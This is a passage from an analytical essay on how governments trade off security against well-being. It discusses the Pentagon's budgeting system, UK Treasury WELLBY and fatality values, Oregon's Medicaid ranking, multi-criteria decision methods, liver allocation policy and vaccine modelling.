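The most ambitious attempt to answer Key's question by analysis began in the US Department of Defense in 1961. The new secretary, Robert McNamara, put Charles Hitch, a RAND Corporation economist, in charge of the department's finances, and Hitch introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had each drawn up its own budget, listing what the money would buy, such as pay, equipment and buildings. Hitch grouped spending by purpose instead. The Navy's missile submarines now appeared beside the Air Force's bombers and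 land-based missiles, because all were meant to deter a nuclear attack.

Officials first set objectives. They then compared ways of meeting each one, projected the costs several years ahead, and turned the first year of the plan into a budget request.

Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and Wayne Smith estimated in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Twice as many would kill 39 per cent but destroy hardly any more industry. The calculation showed how quickly the returns fell, but somebody still had to decide how much destruction was enough to deter an attack. Submarines and bombers served the same purpose, so comparing them didn't require an exchange rate between security and anything else.

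President Lyndon Johnson extended the system to civilian agencies in August 1965. The agencies had to divide their work into programmes with stated objectives, write memoranda comparing the alternatives, and project costs for several years. They produced a lot of paperwork, but Congress and the president's budget office mostly made decisions as they had before. The budget office dropped the requirement in 1971, but the Pentagon kept a version of the system.

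The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, the system's best-known critic, had already argued against the idea behind it. According to a summary of Wildavsky (1964) in *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, he thought a theory of how budgets ought to be divided implicitly imposes somebody's values and so can't provide an adequate basis for choosing between A and B. People settle that choice politically, through votes and vetoes under agreed rules.

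Wildavsky also gave practical reasons for the civilian version's troubles. The Pentagon could hire analysts who had worked on its problems at RAND for years, but a welfare department had nobody comparable. He also thought nobody knew how to do what the system required. Officials had to say what each programme was for, but many programmes serve several aims. A school-lunch programme feeds poor children, helps pupils concentrate and supports farmers, so where it belongs in a budget depends on which aim matters most.

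Wildavsky was probably right that analysis couldn't replace bargaining between departments, but the failure is weak evidence that security and well-being have no common measure. Most agencies lacked the staff and data to compare programmes within their own fields, so they never got as far as comparing one field with another.

### Official prices in Britain

Britain has official money values for both things that S and W produce. They appear in the guidance for appraising spending proposals, which centres on HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). Under this guidance, officials should express costs and benefits in money where they can, in other numbers where they can't, and otherwise in words.

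Officials can make some decisions without putting a price on well-being. In an example from HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, eight weeks of support cost £2,000 per patient and produce 0.63 WELLBYs over a year, or £3,158 per WELLBY. Twelve weeks of group activity cost £550 and produce 0.55 WELLBYs, or £1,000 per WELLBY. The group activity produces a WELLBY for less money, whatever a WELLBY is worth. Officials need a price when they have to compare the group activity with a new road.

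The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, in 2019 prices. Its officials calculated a low value of £10,000 by dividing the price they already put on a year of good health by the number of points of life satisfaction such a year contains. They took a high value of £16,000 from research on how much extra income raises life satisfaction. The official figure is the midpoint. Both methods use evidence, but no evidence favours the midpoint over other values in the range, so the Treasury stipulated it.

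In a worked example about a youth programme, HM Treasury estimates that having a job raises well-being by 0.46 of a point, apart from the effect of the wage, and values this at £5,980 a year (0.46 × £13,000). It also counts each extra pound of income for people in the poorest fifth of the population as £2.40. This weighting raises the programme's estimated employment benefits from £4.6 million to £7.5 million a year. Officials have therefore set a rate for comparing rich and poor people's income, as well as one for converting satisfaction into pounds.

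In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in Parliament whether she planned to update the Green Book's wellbeing guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Reeves pointed to the existing guidance, from 2021, and to the new edition of the Green Book.

British officials weigh deaths using the value of a prevented fatality, their version of the value of a statistical life. HM Treasury warns that leaving this value out of an appraisal would in effect treat safety as worth nothing. But officials are not supposed to use it in emergencies or rescues.

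By 2002, the transport department used a single value of a prevented fatality for road and rail. Hansard (2002) records it as £1.14 million in 2000 prices, and the minister added that final decisions didn't depend on cost-benefit ratios alone. The department bases the current value on a 1999 study and adjusts it as national income per head changes. *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality" (VPF)* concludes that the study fails numerous tests of validity. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, from the transport research organisation TRL, notes that the method of estimating what people would pay for safety has not changed since 1997.

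The figure began as an attempt to discover the rate by asking people, but it now works more like a stipulation. Officials keep it because they need a common number, and they adjust it by a rule instead of asking again.

### Two routes to a rate

Dividing one official price by another gives a rate for S and W. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. That includes £1,694,000 for the human loss and £570,000 for lost output, medical care and other financial costs.

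Preventing a death is valued at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, and a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Prices rose by a little over a quarter between those years, so a WELLBY is worth about £16,500 in 2025 prices. Dividing the two 2025 values gives a rate of about 137 WELLBYs per death, compared with 174 without the price adjustment. Because 137 is well below the break-even rate of 250, W is the better option at this rate.

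HSE's figure covers deaths at work. The Department for Transport publishes its own value for road deaths in its *TAG data book* (2018), last updated in November 2026. That value was £1.7 million in 2012 prices, or roughly £2.4 million after inflation, which would put the rate near 150. W would still come out ahead, because at £16,500 per WELLBY the value of a prevented death would have to exceed £4.1 million to favour S. Using the Treasury's low value for a WELLBY doesn't change the result either, since it raises the rate only to about 178.

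The other method does not use money. If each person saved would have lived another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7.5, preventing a death produces 40 × 7.5 = 300 WELLBYs, and S scores higher.

This result still depends on where the scale's zero point lies. If a life rated 2 is worth no more than not being alive, each year lost counts for 5.5 points, a death counts for 220, and W wins again. The result changes when the zero point passes 1.25, and a survey probably couldn't locate the zero point that precisely.

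Discounting also lowers the value of a prevented death. HM Treasury discounts future effects on life and health by 1.5 per cent a year, which reduces 40 years of life to about 30. A prevented death is then worth about 224 WELLBYs, even with the zero point at 0. W's benefits all arrive in the first year, so they keep their full value.

| Method | WELLBYs per prevented death | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
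| HSE's value for a death ÷ WELLBY value, 2025 prices | 137 | W |
| The same, counting only the human loss | 103 | W |
| 40 years × 7.5 points | 300 | S |
| 40 years × 5.5 points (zero at 2) | 220 | W |
| 40 years × 7.5 points, discounted at 1.5% | 224 | W |

The two routes give different values for a year of life. If we spread HSE's £2,264,000 over 40 years, each year is worth £56,600. But a year of 7.5 WELLBYs, at £16,500 each, is worth about £124,000. Either one of the official values is wrong, or a year of life is worth less than all the satisfaction in it, counted from zero. Officials know that their values may be inconsistent. A scoping study for a group of departments convened by HSE examined whether a value for a year of life could be found that was compatible with the values for a prevented death and a year of good health.

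In its guidance, HM Treasury tells officials to use an existing agreed method for valuing an effect on well-being if there is one, and warns them not to count the same benefit twice. An agreed value exists for a prevented death, so an official who follows this advice will take the first route and recommend W. She can use this rule to choose between the answers, but it gives her no reason to think that 137 is closer to the truth than 300.

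A different fatality value could reverse her recommendation. In 2019 the news site The London Economic reported on an academic study that rejected the official figure, then about £1.8 million, and proposed £8.59 million. Dividing £8.59 million by £13,000 gives a rate of about 660, so S would win easily.

Critics also object that the WELLBY counts a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 the same as a rise from 8 to 9. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested this assumption on 300 people chosen to reflect the British population by age, sex and party. Participants rated the life satisfaction of imaginary people and chose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, some with a risk of death. Regardless of their politics, most valued gains at the bottom of the scale more than gains at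 the top, and participants disliked inequality between people even more than risk to themselves.

If the government adopted those preferences, W would be worth more if its 20,000 beneficiaries were miserable than if they were already content, even with the same half-point gain, so there would be no single rate between deaths and WELLBYs. Cooper and colleagues seem right to argue that averaging satisfaction is already a position on fairness, the one Bentham took. But a government that replaced the straight line with a curve would also have to choose how steep to make it.

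### Security without a price

In practice, officials might never make this calculation for S. HM Treasury counts defence and public safety as parts of national security, and says that effects on national security generally can't be expressed in money. Officials usually assess defence proposals by comparing the costs of different ways to meet an objective, much as Hitch's analysts compared submarines with bombers. An official could price the 40 deaths that S prevents and describe its other effects on security in words, or classify S as a national security programme and price very few of its effects.

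Either way, an appraisal can easily leave out freedom from fear. In the Treasury's youth programme example, a diagram includes the well-being that people gain when they fear crime less, but the calculation excludes all well-being effects of crime because the Home Office's costs of crime already cover the harm to victims' health. This avoids counting that harm twice, but it also seems to leave out people who were afraid and never became victims.

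The Treasury recommends a summary table that lists effects without a price next to the money totals, so that ministers don't compare only the totals. *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* explains that the Treasury does not allocate money by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. The official rates help a department choose between road projects, but ministers still have to answer Key's question and decide how much to spend on roads and how much on the army.

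American officials often use break-even analysis where security benefits are hard to estimate. In guidance from 2003, the White House budget office told agencies that couldn't price a benefit to calculate how large it would have to be for a regulation's benefits to equal its costs. The Department of Homeland Security relies heavily on this method, because it can estimate what an attack would cost but has little basis for estimating how often terrorists will try.

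For example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a rule on airport body scanners in March 2016. A federal court had held in 2011 that the agency should have consulted the public before making the scanners a primary screening method. The TSA compared the cost of the scanners with the losses from a successful attack, and calculated how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to justify their cost.

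This calculation still needs an exchange rate, because the estimate of losses already puts a price on the deaths in an attack. It leaves open only the number of attacks. At British prices, for example, W is worth 10,000 × £16,500 = £165 million, and S would have to prevent about 73 deaths a year to match it. If an attack would kill 200 people, S would need to stop one every 2.7 years. A minister who expects S to stop one every five years can conclude that W is better, but only if she accepts the official prices.

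The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart had published their own analysis of the scanners in 2011. They assumed that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year, that a successful attack would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion, and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 per cent, since airports already had other defences. We can check their main result from the middle of each range:

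$1.2 billion ÷ (0.075 × $26 billion) ≈ 0.6 attacks a year.

The scanners would therefore pay for themselves only if terrorists would otherwise attack from American airports more than once every two years. Mueller and Stewart calculated that there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90 per cent sure that the scanners were worth the money.

They complained generally that security agencies dwell on how terrible an attack would be and rarely state how likely it is or how much a particular measure reduces the risk. Leaving out the risk reduction matters a great deal. With the same costs and losses, if the scanners stopped every attack and nothing else stopped any, they would break even by preventing one attack every 22 years. A break-even figure can therefore make a measure look cost-effective only because the calculation credits it with all the protection passengers have.

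Mueller and Stewart's estimate of risk reduction was a judgement, and secret intelligence might have justified a higher one. But they stated it, so a defender of the scanners could say which number she would change. Neither calculation includes a price for passengers' privacy, which many opponents of the scanners cared about most.

### Oregon's list

In the late 1980s, officials in Oregon set out to rank medical treatments by formula. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to more residents without an unlimited budget. It planned to do this by covering fewer treatments. A commission collected data on more than 1,600 combinations of an illness and a treatment, and ranked each one by

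cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years that the improvement lasts).

The weights for quality of life came largely from a telephone survey of about a thousand residents. To that extent, the commission was trying to find the rates at which Oregonians would trade one symptom for another.

It produced a first list in May 1990, and many people found the results absurd. Capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman. The physician David Hadorn explained the ranking in a 1991 article. A cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), for four years. The surgery cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both treatments therefore cost roughly $118 per year of full-quality life.

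The formula added up small benefits across many people. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth, and 105 × 0.08 × 4 comes to about 34 years of full-quality life, the same as the operation. Hadorn thought the list violated the "rule of rescue", people's sense of duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. The case resembles the choice between S and W, where half a point for each of 20,000 people is weighed against 40 lives.

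Many of the commission's estimates of costs and benefits were crude. Better data would have moved individual treatments, but a cheap enough treatment for a minor complaint would still have ranked above some life-saving ones. The commission instead sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as acute conditions that are fatal without treatment, and ranked the categories by its own judgement after public meetings. It then moved individual treatments by hand where their positions seemed wrong. The 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

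Federal officials refused permission in 1992, saying that judgements about quality of life could discriminate against disabled people. The state revised its method again, got approval in 1993, and started the scheme in 1994.

Oregon tried to measure the rates but ended up negotiating the ranking. The commissioners changed the list partly because of public pressure, but also because the formula didn't express their values. Most of them, like most other people, thought that saving a woman's life was more important than capping 105 teeth, and the formula implied otherwise. Someone who believes that a correct rate exists could say that public pressure distorted a sound calculation, but that would leave out this second reason.

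### Changing a rate and declining to state one

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, using a cost threshold for new medicines. For about two decades, it normally recommended a medicine if an extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) cost less than £20,000, and needed further reasons to accept a higher cost per QALY, up to £30,000 or more.

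In December 2025 the British government announced that this range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The change was part of an agreement with the United States about medicine prices and tariffs. Drug companies had argued for years that Britain paid too little for new medicines, and the US government had begun making a similar complaint.

No new study had shown that a QALY was worth £5,000 more than before, and the existing research supported a lower figure. In 2015, the health economist Karl Claxton and his colleagues estimated that the health service produced an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still roughly right after inflation, a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY takes money from treatments that would have done more for patients' health.

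A minister could answer that the agreement also protects British exports and encourages companies to invest in research, and that these benefits are worth some loss of health. That may be true, but it is an argument about trade, which the threshold does not measure. The government negotiated the new rate with people outside the health service, then in effect stipulated it for the health service.

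In its analysis of a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still put one on the rule's costs to companies. For decades it had estimated how many early deaths its rules would prevent by reducing these pollutants, and multiplied the total by the value of a statistical life. The EPA argued that earlier estimates had given "false precision". It said it would keep estimating emissions, but would not put a money value on the health effects until it had enough confidence in its models.

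The EPA's stated reason for not putting a dollar value on the health benefits was uncertainty, not that health and money have no common measure. The uncertainty is real, because estimates of deaths at low levels of pollution depend on contested assumptions. But an analyst who is unsure whether a benefit is worth $10 billion or $40 billion can report both figures. When officials price the costs but not the benefits, a reader who compares the totals will count the benefits as zero, which is the mistake HM Treasury warns British officials about.

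A government that declines to put a price on deaths can still count them. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would cost about $590 million in 2032 and prevent up to 4,500 early deaths. If it prevents 4,500, the limit is worth having as long as preventing a death is worth more than about $131,000. A reader who rejects every official value for life can still use that threshold, but she couldn't calculate it from a list of costs and tonnes of pollution.

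The agency still has to decide how strict to make each limit, so its decisions will imply bounds on the rate, as the official's choice between S and W did. Critics will find these bounds harder to work out.

### The case for stipulating a rate

The evidence did not fully determine the rate for any of these governments. Even where they measured something, they had to choose a midpoint, a zero point or a rule for adding small benefits together. But having to make such choices is a poor reason to avoid stating a rate. The choice of which temperature to call zero is also a convention, and laboratories benefit from sharing it.

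The main benefit of a fixed rate for a government is consistency. If road and rail use the same value for saving a life, officials who want to spend four times as much to save a rail passenger as to save a driver have to explain why. A fixed rate also protects people who have no lobby, such as those whom a flood barrier will save next year. They don't know who they are, so they can't describe their losses to a minister as victims of a recent attack can.

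Boot's objection still applies, because the people who would have gained from W can ask why the Treasury used £13,000 rather than £8,000. If the rate is stipulated, the official can at least tell them she used the same number for everyone else that year. That shows she treated them fairly relative to others, but not that the number was right.

A published rate is also easier to challenge. Critics could test the 1999 study because the government had said its fatality value came from that study. Oregonians could object to where tooth capping ranked because the commission had published its list. Nobody can check whether a minister who weighs deaths against life satisfaction in her head used the same weights last month, though she may weigh them more wisely than any formula.

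Stipulated rates also have drawbacks. Officials who use a number every day can forget how weak its basis is, and they may neglect whatever it leaves out, such as fear. A rate can also stay in use after the evidence for it is out of date. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* records an MP asking about raising the value of a prevented fatality for road schemes. The department replied that a consortium of government bodies already kept the value under review and was making plans to act on a 2020 study. Being able to challenge a rate is much less useful if the people who set it can keep reviewing it indefinitely without changing it.

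## What can a model settle without an exchange rate?

Before officials agree on any exchange rate, they can use a model to predict what each programme would achieve, rule out programmes that are worse than another in every respect, and find the rates at which the ranking of the rest would change.

Predicting consequences is the least controversial of these tasks. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) quotes an interpretation of Max Weber in which people can learn from science how to reach a goal and what else their actions will cause, but not which goals to pursue. Manski also criticizes "incredible certitude", by which he means exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. He would rather analysts reported the bounds that follow from assumptions they can defend.

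Suppose the evidence shows only that S prevents between 25 and 60 deaths. The break-even rate then lies between about 167 (10,000 ÷ 60) and 400 (10,000 ÷ 25) WELLBYs per prevented death. An official with a firm rate of 300 can't tell which programme is better, but one with a rate of 450 can, because S is better even if it prevents only 25 deaths. So two officials who seem to disagree about values may only have different guesses about the facts, and better data could resolve their disagreement.

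### Programmes that nobody needs to choose

Let's return to exact predictions and add three mixed programmes that cost the same as S and W:

| Programme | Deaths prevented | WELLBYs | Best if a prevented death is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40 | 0 | more than 450 WELLBYs |
| Mix A | 30 | 4,500 | 200 to 450 |
| Mix B | 25 | 4,000 | (never best) |
| Mix C | 15 | 7,500 | 167 to 200 |
| W | 0 | 10,000 | less than 167 |

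Mix A dominates Mix B because it prevents more deaths and produces more WELLBYs. Anyone who wants more of both values should prefer Mix A, whatever their exchange rate. The other four programmes form the Pareto frontier, where switching from one programme to another always means giving up some of one value to gain some of the other.

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring options on the frontier. S prevents 10 more deaths than Mix A but produces 4,500 fewer WELLBYs, so it is better only at rates above 450 WELLBYs per death prevented. Ministers with rates of 210 and 390 value a life quite differently, but both should choose Mix A.

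Whether one programme dominates another depends on the list of criteria. If Mix A involved reading people's messages and Mix B didn't, adding privacy as a criterion would put Mix B back on the frontier. A dominated programme can also be better than one on the frontier. At an exchange rate of 300, Mix B is worth 25 × 300 + 4,000 = 11,500 WELLBYs, compared with 10,000 for W. Officials should therefore keep Mix B in reserve in case Mix A can't go ahead.

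### The compromise that no weights select

Analysts often go on to combine the scores into one number, which is called scalarisation. The usual method is a weighted sum, and many people regard it as neutral as long as they can vary the weights. It isn't. Consider three options scored out of ten for security and well-being:

| Option (security, well-being) | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | With 0.5 and 0.5 | With 0.7 and 0.3 |
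|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

None of the three options dominates another, but (4, 4) never has the highest weighted total. If the weight on security is *w* and the weight on well-being is 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). The compromise beats the first option only if *w* is below 0.4 and the last only if *w* is above 0.6, so it can't beat both.

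On a graph, a straight line between the two extreme options passes through (5, 5), so the compromise at (4, 4) lies below it. No choice of weights gives a point below this line the highest weighted sum. If the compromise scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest sum at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

A defender of weighted sums could argue that (4, 4) should be rejected, because a government choosing for 100 similar towns could give each extreme option to half of them and average 5 points on both values. This is a good reply if only the average matters. But the residents of a town with no security may not care about the average, and a country that can choose only once can't combine the two extremes this way. The weighted sum also assumes that the tenth point of security is worth as much as the first. If we add the square roots of the scores instead, so that each further point counts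 for less, (4, 4) gets 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme gets about 3.2.

If an analyst avoids picking a weight by running her model with every weight from 0 to 1, and shows ministers the winners, they will see only two extreme options and may conclude that no compromise exists. She can find the compromise by requiring at least 3 points of well-being and then looking for the option with the most security.

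A change of units can also reverse the ranking. Suppose an analyst counts deaths prevented and thousands of WELLBYs, and weights the two counts equally. S scores 40 and W scores 10, so S wins. If she records WELLBYs in hundreds but forgets to divide their weight by ten, W scores 100 and wins.

To avoid this, many analysts rescale each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. With equal weights, S and W then tie at 1 point each. Adding a curfew that would prevent 80 deaths but reduce well-being by 30,000 WELLBYs breaks the tie. S gets half a point for deaths, since 40 is halfway from 0 to 80, and three-quarters of a point for WELLBYs, since 0 is three-quarters of the way from −30,000 to 10,000. W still gets 1 point, so S wins by 1.25 to 1. Equal weights implied a rate of 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 WELLBYs per death prevented before the curfew was added and 40,000 ÷ 80 = 500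 afterwards.

### Outranking

Some methods compare options without adding up amounts. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. Suppose officials apply the basic version to S and W, giving 40 per cent of the weight to deaths, 35 per cent to life satisfaction and 25 per cent to freedom from fear, and S does better than W on freedom from fear.

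1. Add up the weights of the criteria on which S is at least as good as W. S leads on deaths and fear, so it gets 65 per cent. W gets 35.
2. Compare the result with a required majority, say 60 per cent. S passes and W fails.
3. Check for vetoes. If W's lead on any criterion exceeds a set limit, S does not outrank it. W leads by 10,000 WELLBYs, so a limit of 12,000 lets S through and a limit of 8,000 blocks it.
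4. Repeat this for every pair of options, in both directions, and use the results to draw up a shortlist or a ranking.

With the lower limit, neither programme outranks the other, and the method reports them as incomparable. A weighted sum can't give that answer.

The weights work like votes rather than exchange rates. S gets its 40 per cent for preventing 40 more deaths than W, but in the basic version it would get the same for preventing one more. Later versions give partial credit for small leads. Still, avoiding a rate by ignoring amounts is a serious drawback, because most people think it matters whether a programme saves one person or 40.

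The veto makes amounts matter again, but it also commits the model to a strong view about value. With a limit of 8,000 WELLBYs, no number of prevented deaths could justify a larger loss of life satisfaction. Few officials would say that if asked directly, and it is harder to defend than an exchange rate of 300.

The choice of criteria matters just as much. Suppose an analyst decides that fear matters only because it makes people less satisfied, and merges it with life satisfaction. The merged criterion carries 60 per cent of the weight, and W leads on it. W then outranks S unless there is a veto on deaths, even though neither programme has changed.

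### Munda's social evaluation

Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, defends such methods for public decisions. Like Chang, he thinks options can be comparable without a common unit, and adds that each unit of measurement serves a particular aim. The ecological footprint, for example, converts people's consumption and waste into the area of land needed to support them. Munda points out that Rome could reduce its footprint by replacing the Coliseum with a wood.

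In his "social multi-criteria evaluation", analysts first identify the groups with a stake in the decision and decide which options, criteria and weights to include. For S and W, the groups might include residents who fear attacks, people with depression and campaigners for privacy. The analysts then score each option on each criterion in its own units, which gives a table that Munda calls an impact matrix. Next, they apply a mathematical rule to compare the options. Finally, they check whether outsiders can follow each step.

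Munda thinks this deals with two difficulties together, that deaths, income and privacy have no common unit and that groups in society hold different but legitimate values. His example is a World Bank document that suggested sending toxic waste to Africa because compensation would be cheap there. He argues that accepting a low price for harm to poor people is a political decision, even when an economist presents it as a technical one.

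A table with separate rows would make such a decision easier to see. But the analysts still have to choose the rows, and Munda accepts that the result depends on how they frame the problem. He limits the role of mathematics to keeping results consistent with assumptions.

The mathematical rule also requires judgement. Munda describes an indifference threshold, where differences no larger than the threshold don't count. If it is set at two deaths, somebody has to decide that two deaths are too few to matter. A programme that prevents 40 deaths then counts as equal to one that prevents 42, and 42 counts as equal to 44, yet 44 counts as better than 40. Munda adds that when scores only rank the options, criteria are treated like voters, so Arrow's theorem applies and the combined ranking can be circular, as it can in majority voting.

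Munda accepts money values as the only way to express how much a society will pay for a given aim. But he goes too far when he calls incommensurability the only rational basis for comparing policies. His Coliseum example shows that an index that ignores heritage produces absurd results. An index with enough weight on heritage would favor keeping the Coliseum, and his argument doesn't rule out finding that weight.

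### Sen's unfinished rankings

Amartya Sen has long argued that people can reason well with a ranking that has gaps. Like Rabinowicz, he calls one option better only when every reasonable set of weights favours it, and he leaves other pairs unranked. In a 1997 article he distinguished the best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a "maximal" option, which is not worse than any alternative. He illustrated this with the old story of the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Both haystacks were maximal, and choosing either would have been more sensible than starving.

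If reasonable rates run from 150 to 400, as in the earlier example, only two of the ten pairs of programmes in the table have a clear winner. Mix A is better than both Mix B and S. Ruling out those two reduces the five programmes to a shortlist of Mix A, Mix C and W.

If public debate narrows the range to 210–390, five of the ten pairs still have no winner, including S and W. But Mix A beats all four rivals at every remaining rate, so ministers know which programme to fund without agreeing on a rate or completing the ranking. This is the best argument for Sen's approach, because governments need a good choice more often than a full ranking.

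The drawback is that if several options remain on the shortlist, Boot's objection applies again, and ministers cannot give the people who lose out a reason for the choice. Someone also has to justify the limits of the range, because raising the lower limit from 150 to 210 removed both Mix C and W.

### Putting one value first

Lexical priority, a form of the trumping described earlier, needs no exchange rate because it ranks the values themselves. A lower-ranked value counts only when options tie on the higher one, just as dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If preventing deaths comes first, S beats every other programme in the table. Exact ties in the number of deaths are rare, so well-being would hardly ever affect a decision.

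The rule is more plausible for requirements that a policy can meet in full. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that the medical ethicist Robert Veatch proposed ranking principles of justice above the pursuit of good outcomes. A hospital can stop discriminating by race and then try to save as many patients as possible, but a government that had to finish preventing deaths before turning to well-being would never get to well-being.

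American rules for allocating livers illustrate a drawback of strict priority. The rules sort patients into classes by urgency and location, and each class gets offers before the next. UNOS, the organisation that ran the transplant system, objected in its *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Concept Paper* (2022) that a patient on the wrong side of a boundary can't move ahead of someone on the other side, however strong the rest of her case. The boundaries depend partly on the MELD score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die without a transplant. *Impact of Model for End-stage Liver Disease Cutoffs on Liver Transplant Access* (2026) found that cut-offs in this score create jumps in access that don't match how ill patients are.

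A minimum threshold is less strict. In *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, Lin (2025) proposes giving each liver to the patient who would benefit most, unless that means passing over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. Lin tested the rule at different thresholds in simulations with American registry data.

A threshold rule requires a minimum number of prevented deaths, then selects the programme with the most WELLBYs among those that meet it. In the table of programmes, a minimum of 15 selects Mix C, a minimum of 16 selects Mix A, which produces 3,000 fewer WELLBYs than Mix C, and a minimum of 31 selects S. No programme meets a minimum of 41. Under this rule, no amount of well-being makes up for a death below the minimum, and preventing more deaths above it counts only to break ties on well-being. Few people hold either view, so a threshold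 is better understood as a simple way to choose a point on the frontier. It is no easier to justify than an exchange rate, although it is easier to explain to the public.

### Urgency and distance in liver allocation

In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019) compared many ways of distributing livers across the United States. They simulated each policy 20 times with records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. The outcomes included deaths, how far the organs travelled, and how much the typical MELD score at transplant differed between areas. A large difference in MELD scores means that patients in some areas have to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they get a liver, which is unfair to them.

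One group of policies ranks most patients by a single formula:

priority = urgency score − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

The number λ is an exchange rate between urgency and distance. If λ is 0.01 per nautical mile, a patient 500 nautical miles further away needs 5 more points of urgency to get the same priority. If λ is 0, distance makes no difference and the sickest patients come first. The researchers ran the simulation with different values of λ, and with different districts and circles around hospitals, and drew curves of each policy's gains and losses. They offer the curves for assessing policies and leave it to policymakers to choose a point on them.

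Their most striking result came from replacing MELD with a new urgency score, which the team had built with machine learning to predict whether a patient will die or leave the waiting list within three months. Under the existing district rules, the new score reduced simulated deaths by an average of 418 a year. It identified the patients in danger more accurately, so the same number of livers could save more people without anyone having to decide how many miles a life is worth. A simulation of past patients can't show how hospitals would respond to a new score, but even a fraction of this gain would matter more than many adjustments to λ.

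*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* reports a similar improvement from a points system. Over three simulated years, replacing rules based on circles around the donor hospital with the points system reduced deaths from 7,771 to 7,679 and the average distance organs travelled from 273 to 264 nautical miles. The points system therefore dominates on those two criteria. But organs travelled further for the most urgent patients and less far for the others, so neither system dominates if an analyst treats distance for the most urgent patients as a separate criterion.

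Someone still has to choose the weights in a points system. *Ethics-by-design*, by Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, presents a tool that lets people without technical training explore how different policies would turn out before they choose. Choosing the weights can still take a long time. According to a UNOS paper (2024), the committee designing the liver score was consulting the public for the fourth time.

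### Equal outcomes or fewer days in hospital

*Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease* (Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies the weights. It models Covid-19 vaccination in a city based on Melbourne, with 5 million people, of whom 605,000 are 70 or older. An infection led on average to about 30 times as many days in hospital for the older group as for the younger. The burden of vaccine side effects was three times as high for the younger group, mainly because young men have a higher risk of heart inflammation.

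Each strategy specified what share of each group to vaccinate. The researchers scored it on total days in hospital, how unequally illness affected the two groups, and how unequally side effects affected them. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and combined the three scores in a weighted sum.

With unlimited vaccine, the best strategy was to vaccinate everyone, whatever the weight on equal illness. Vaccinating younger people also protected older ones by slowing the spread, so the aims of equality and fewer days in hospital didn't conflict. But once the weight on equal side effects passed about 0.1, the best strategy was to vaccinate only about 30 per cent of the younger group, which meant more illness overall.

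With only a million doses, the best strategy under most weights was to vaccinate everyone over 70 and give the rest to younger people. Giving equal illness a weight of up to 0.8 did not change this. When that weight was close to 1, the best strategy withheld the remaining 395,000 doses from younger people, because letting more of them fall ill brought the two groups closer to equal illness. A weight of 0.5 or more on equal side effects left many older people unvaccinated.

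People who disagree about how much it matters that illness is distributed equally would therefore nearly always choose the same strategy. This agreement comes from the facts about this disease and this vaccine. Zarebski and colleagues expect other cases to differ, for instance when the people who spread a disease are not those it harms most.

The weight of 0.1 on side effects is harder to interpret. Side effects are most unequal if only the younger group gets the vaccine. By the study's figures, its members would then spend about 1,500 days in hospital because of side effects, 182 more than in proportion to their share of the population, and the older group would spend 182 fewer. The measure adds these two differences, so its highest value is about 364 days. If everyone caught Covid-19 unvaccinated, illness would cause about 59,000 days in hospital. Rescaling gives both criteria the same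 range, so a minister who picked 0.1 because it sounded small would probably still be giving a day of inequality in side effects more than ten times the influence of a day of illness.

Zarebski and colleagues also found that the best strategies tended to match one of the extreme sets of weights, with sudden jumps between them. This may be because no good compromise exists. But a weighted sum would also miss any compromise that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, so varying the weights can't show which explanation is right.

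The study gives no guidance on which weights to choose. It also leaves out people's preferences about vaccination and whether a government may compel it, which the researchers think may be impossible to quantify. For some readers, the most useful result will be the policy of withholding doses. Many people who care about equality would reject that policy immediately and would probably conclude that the measure of equality was wrong rather than that its weight was too high.

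### When the frontier has only two options

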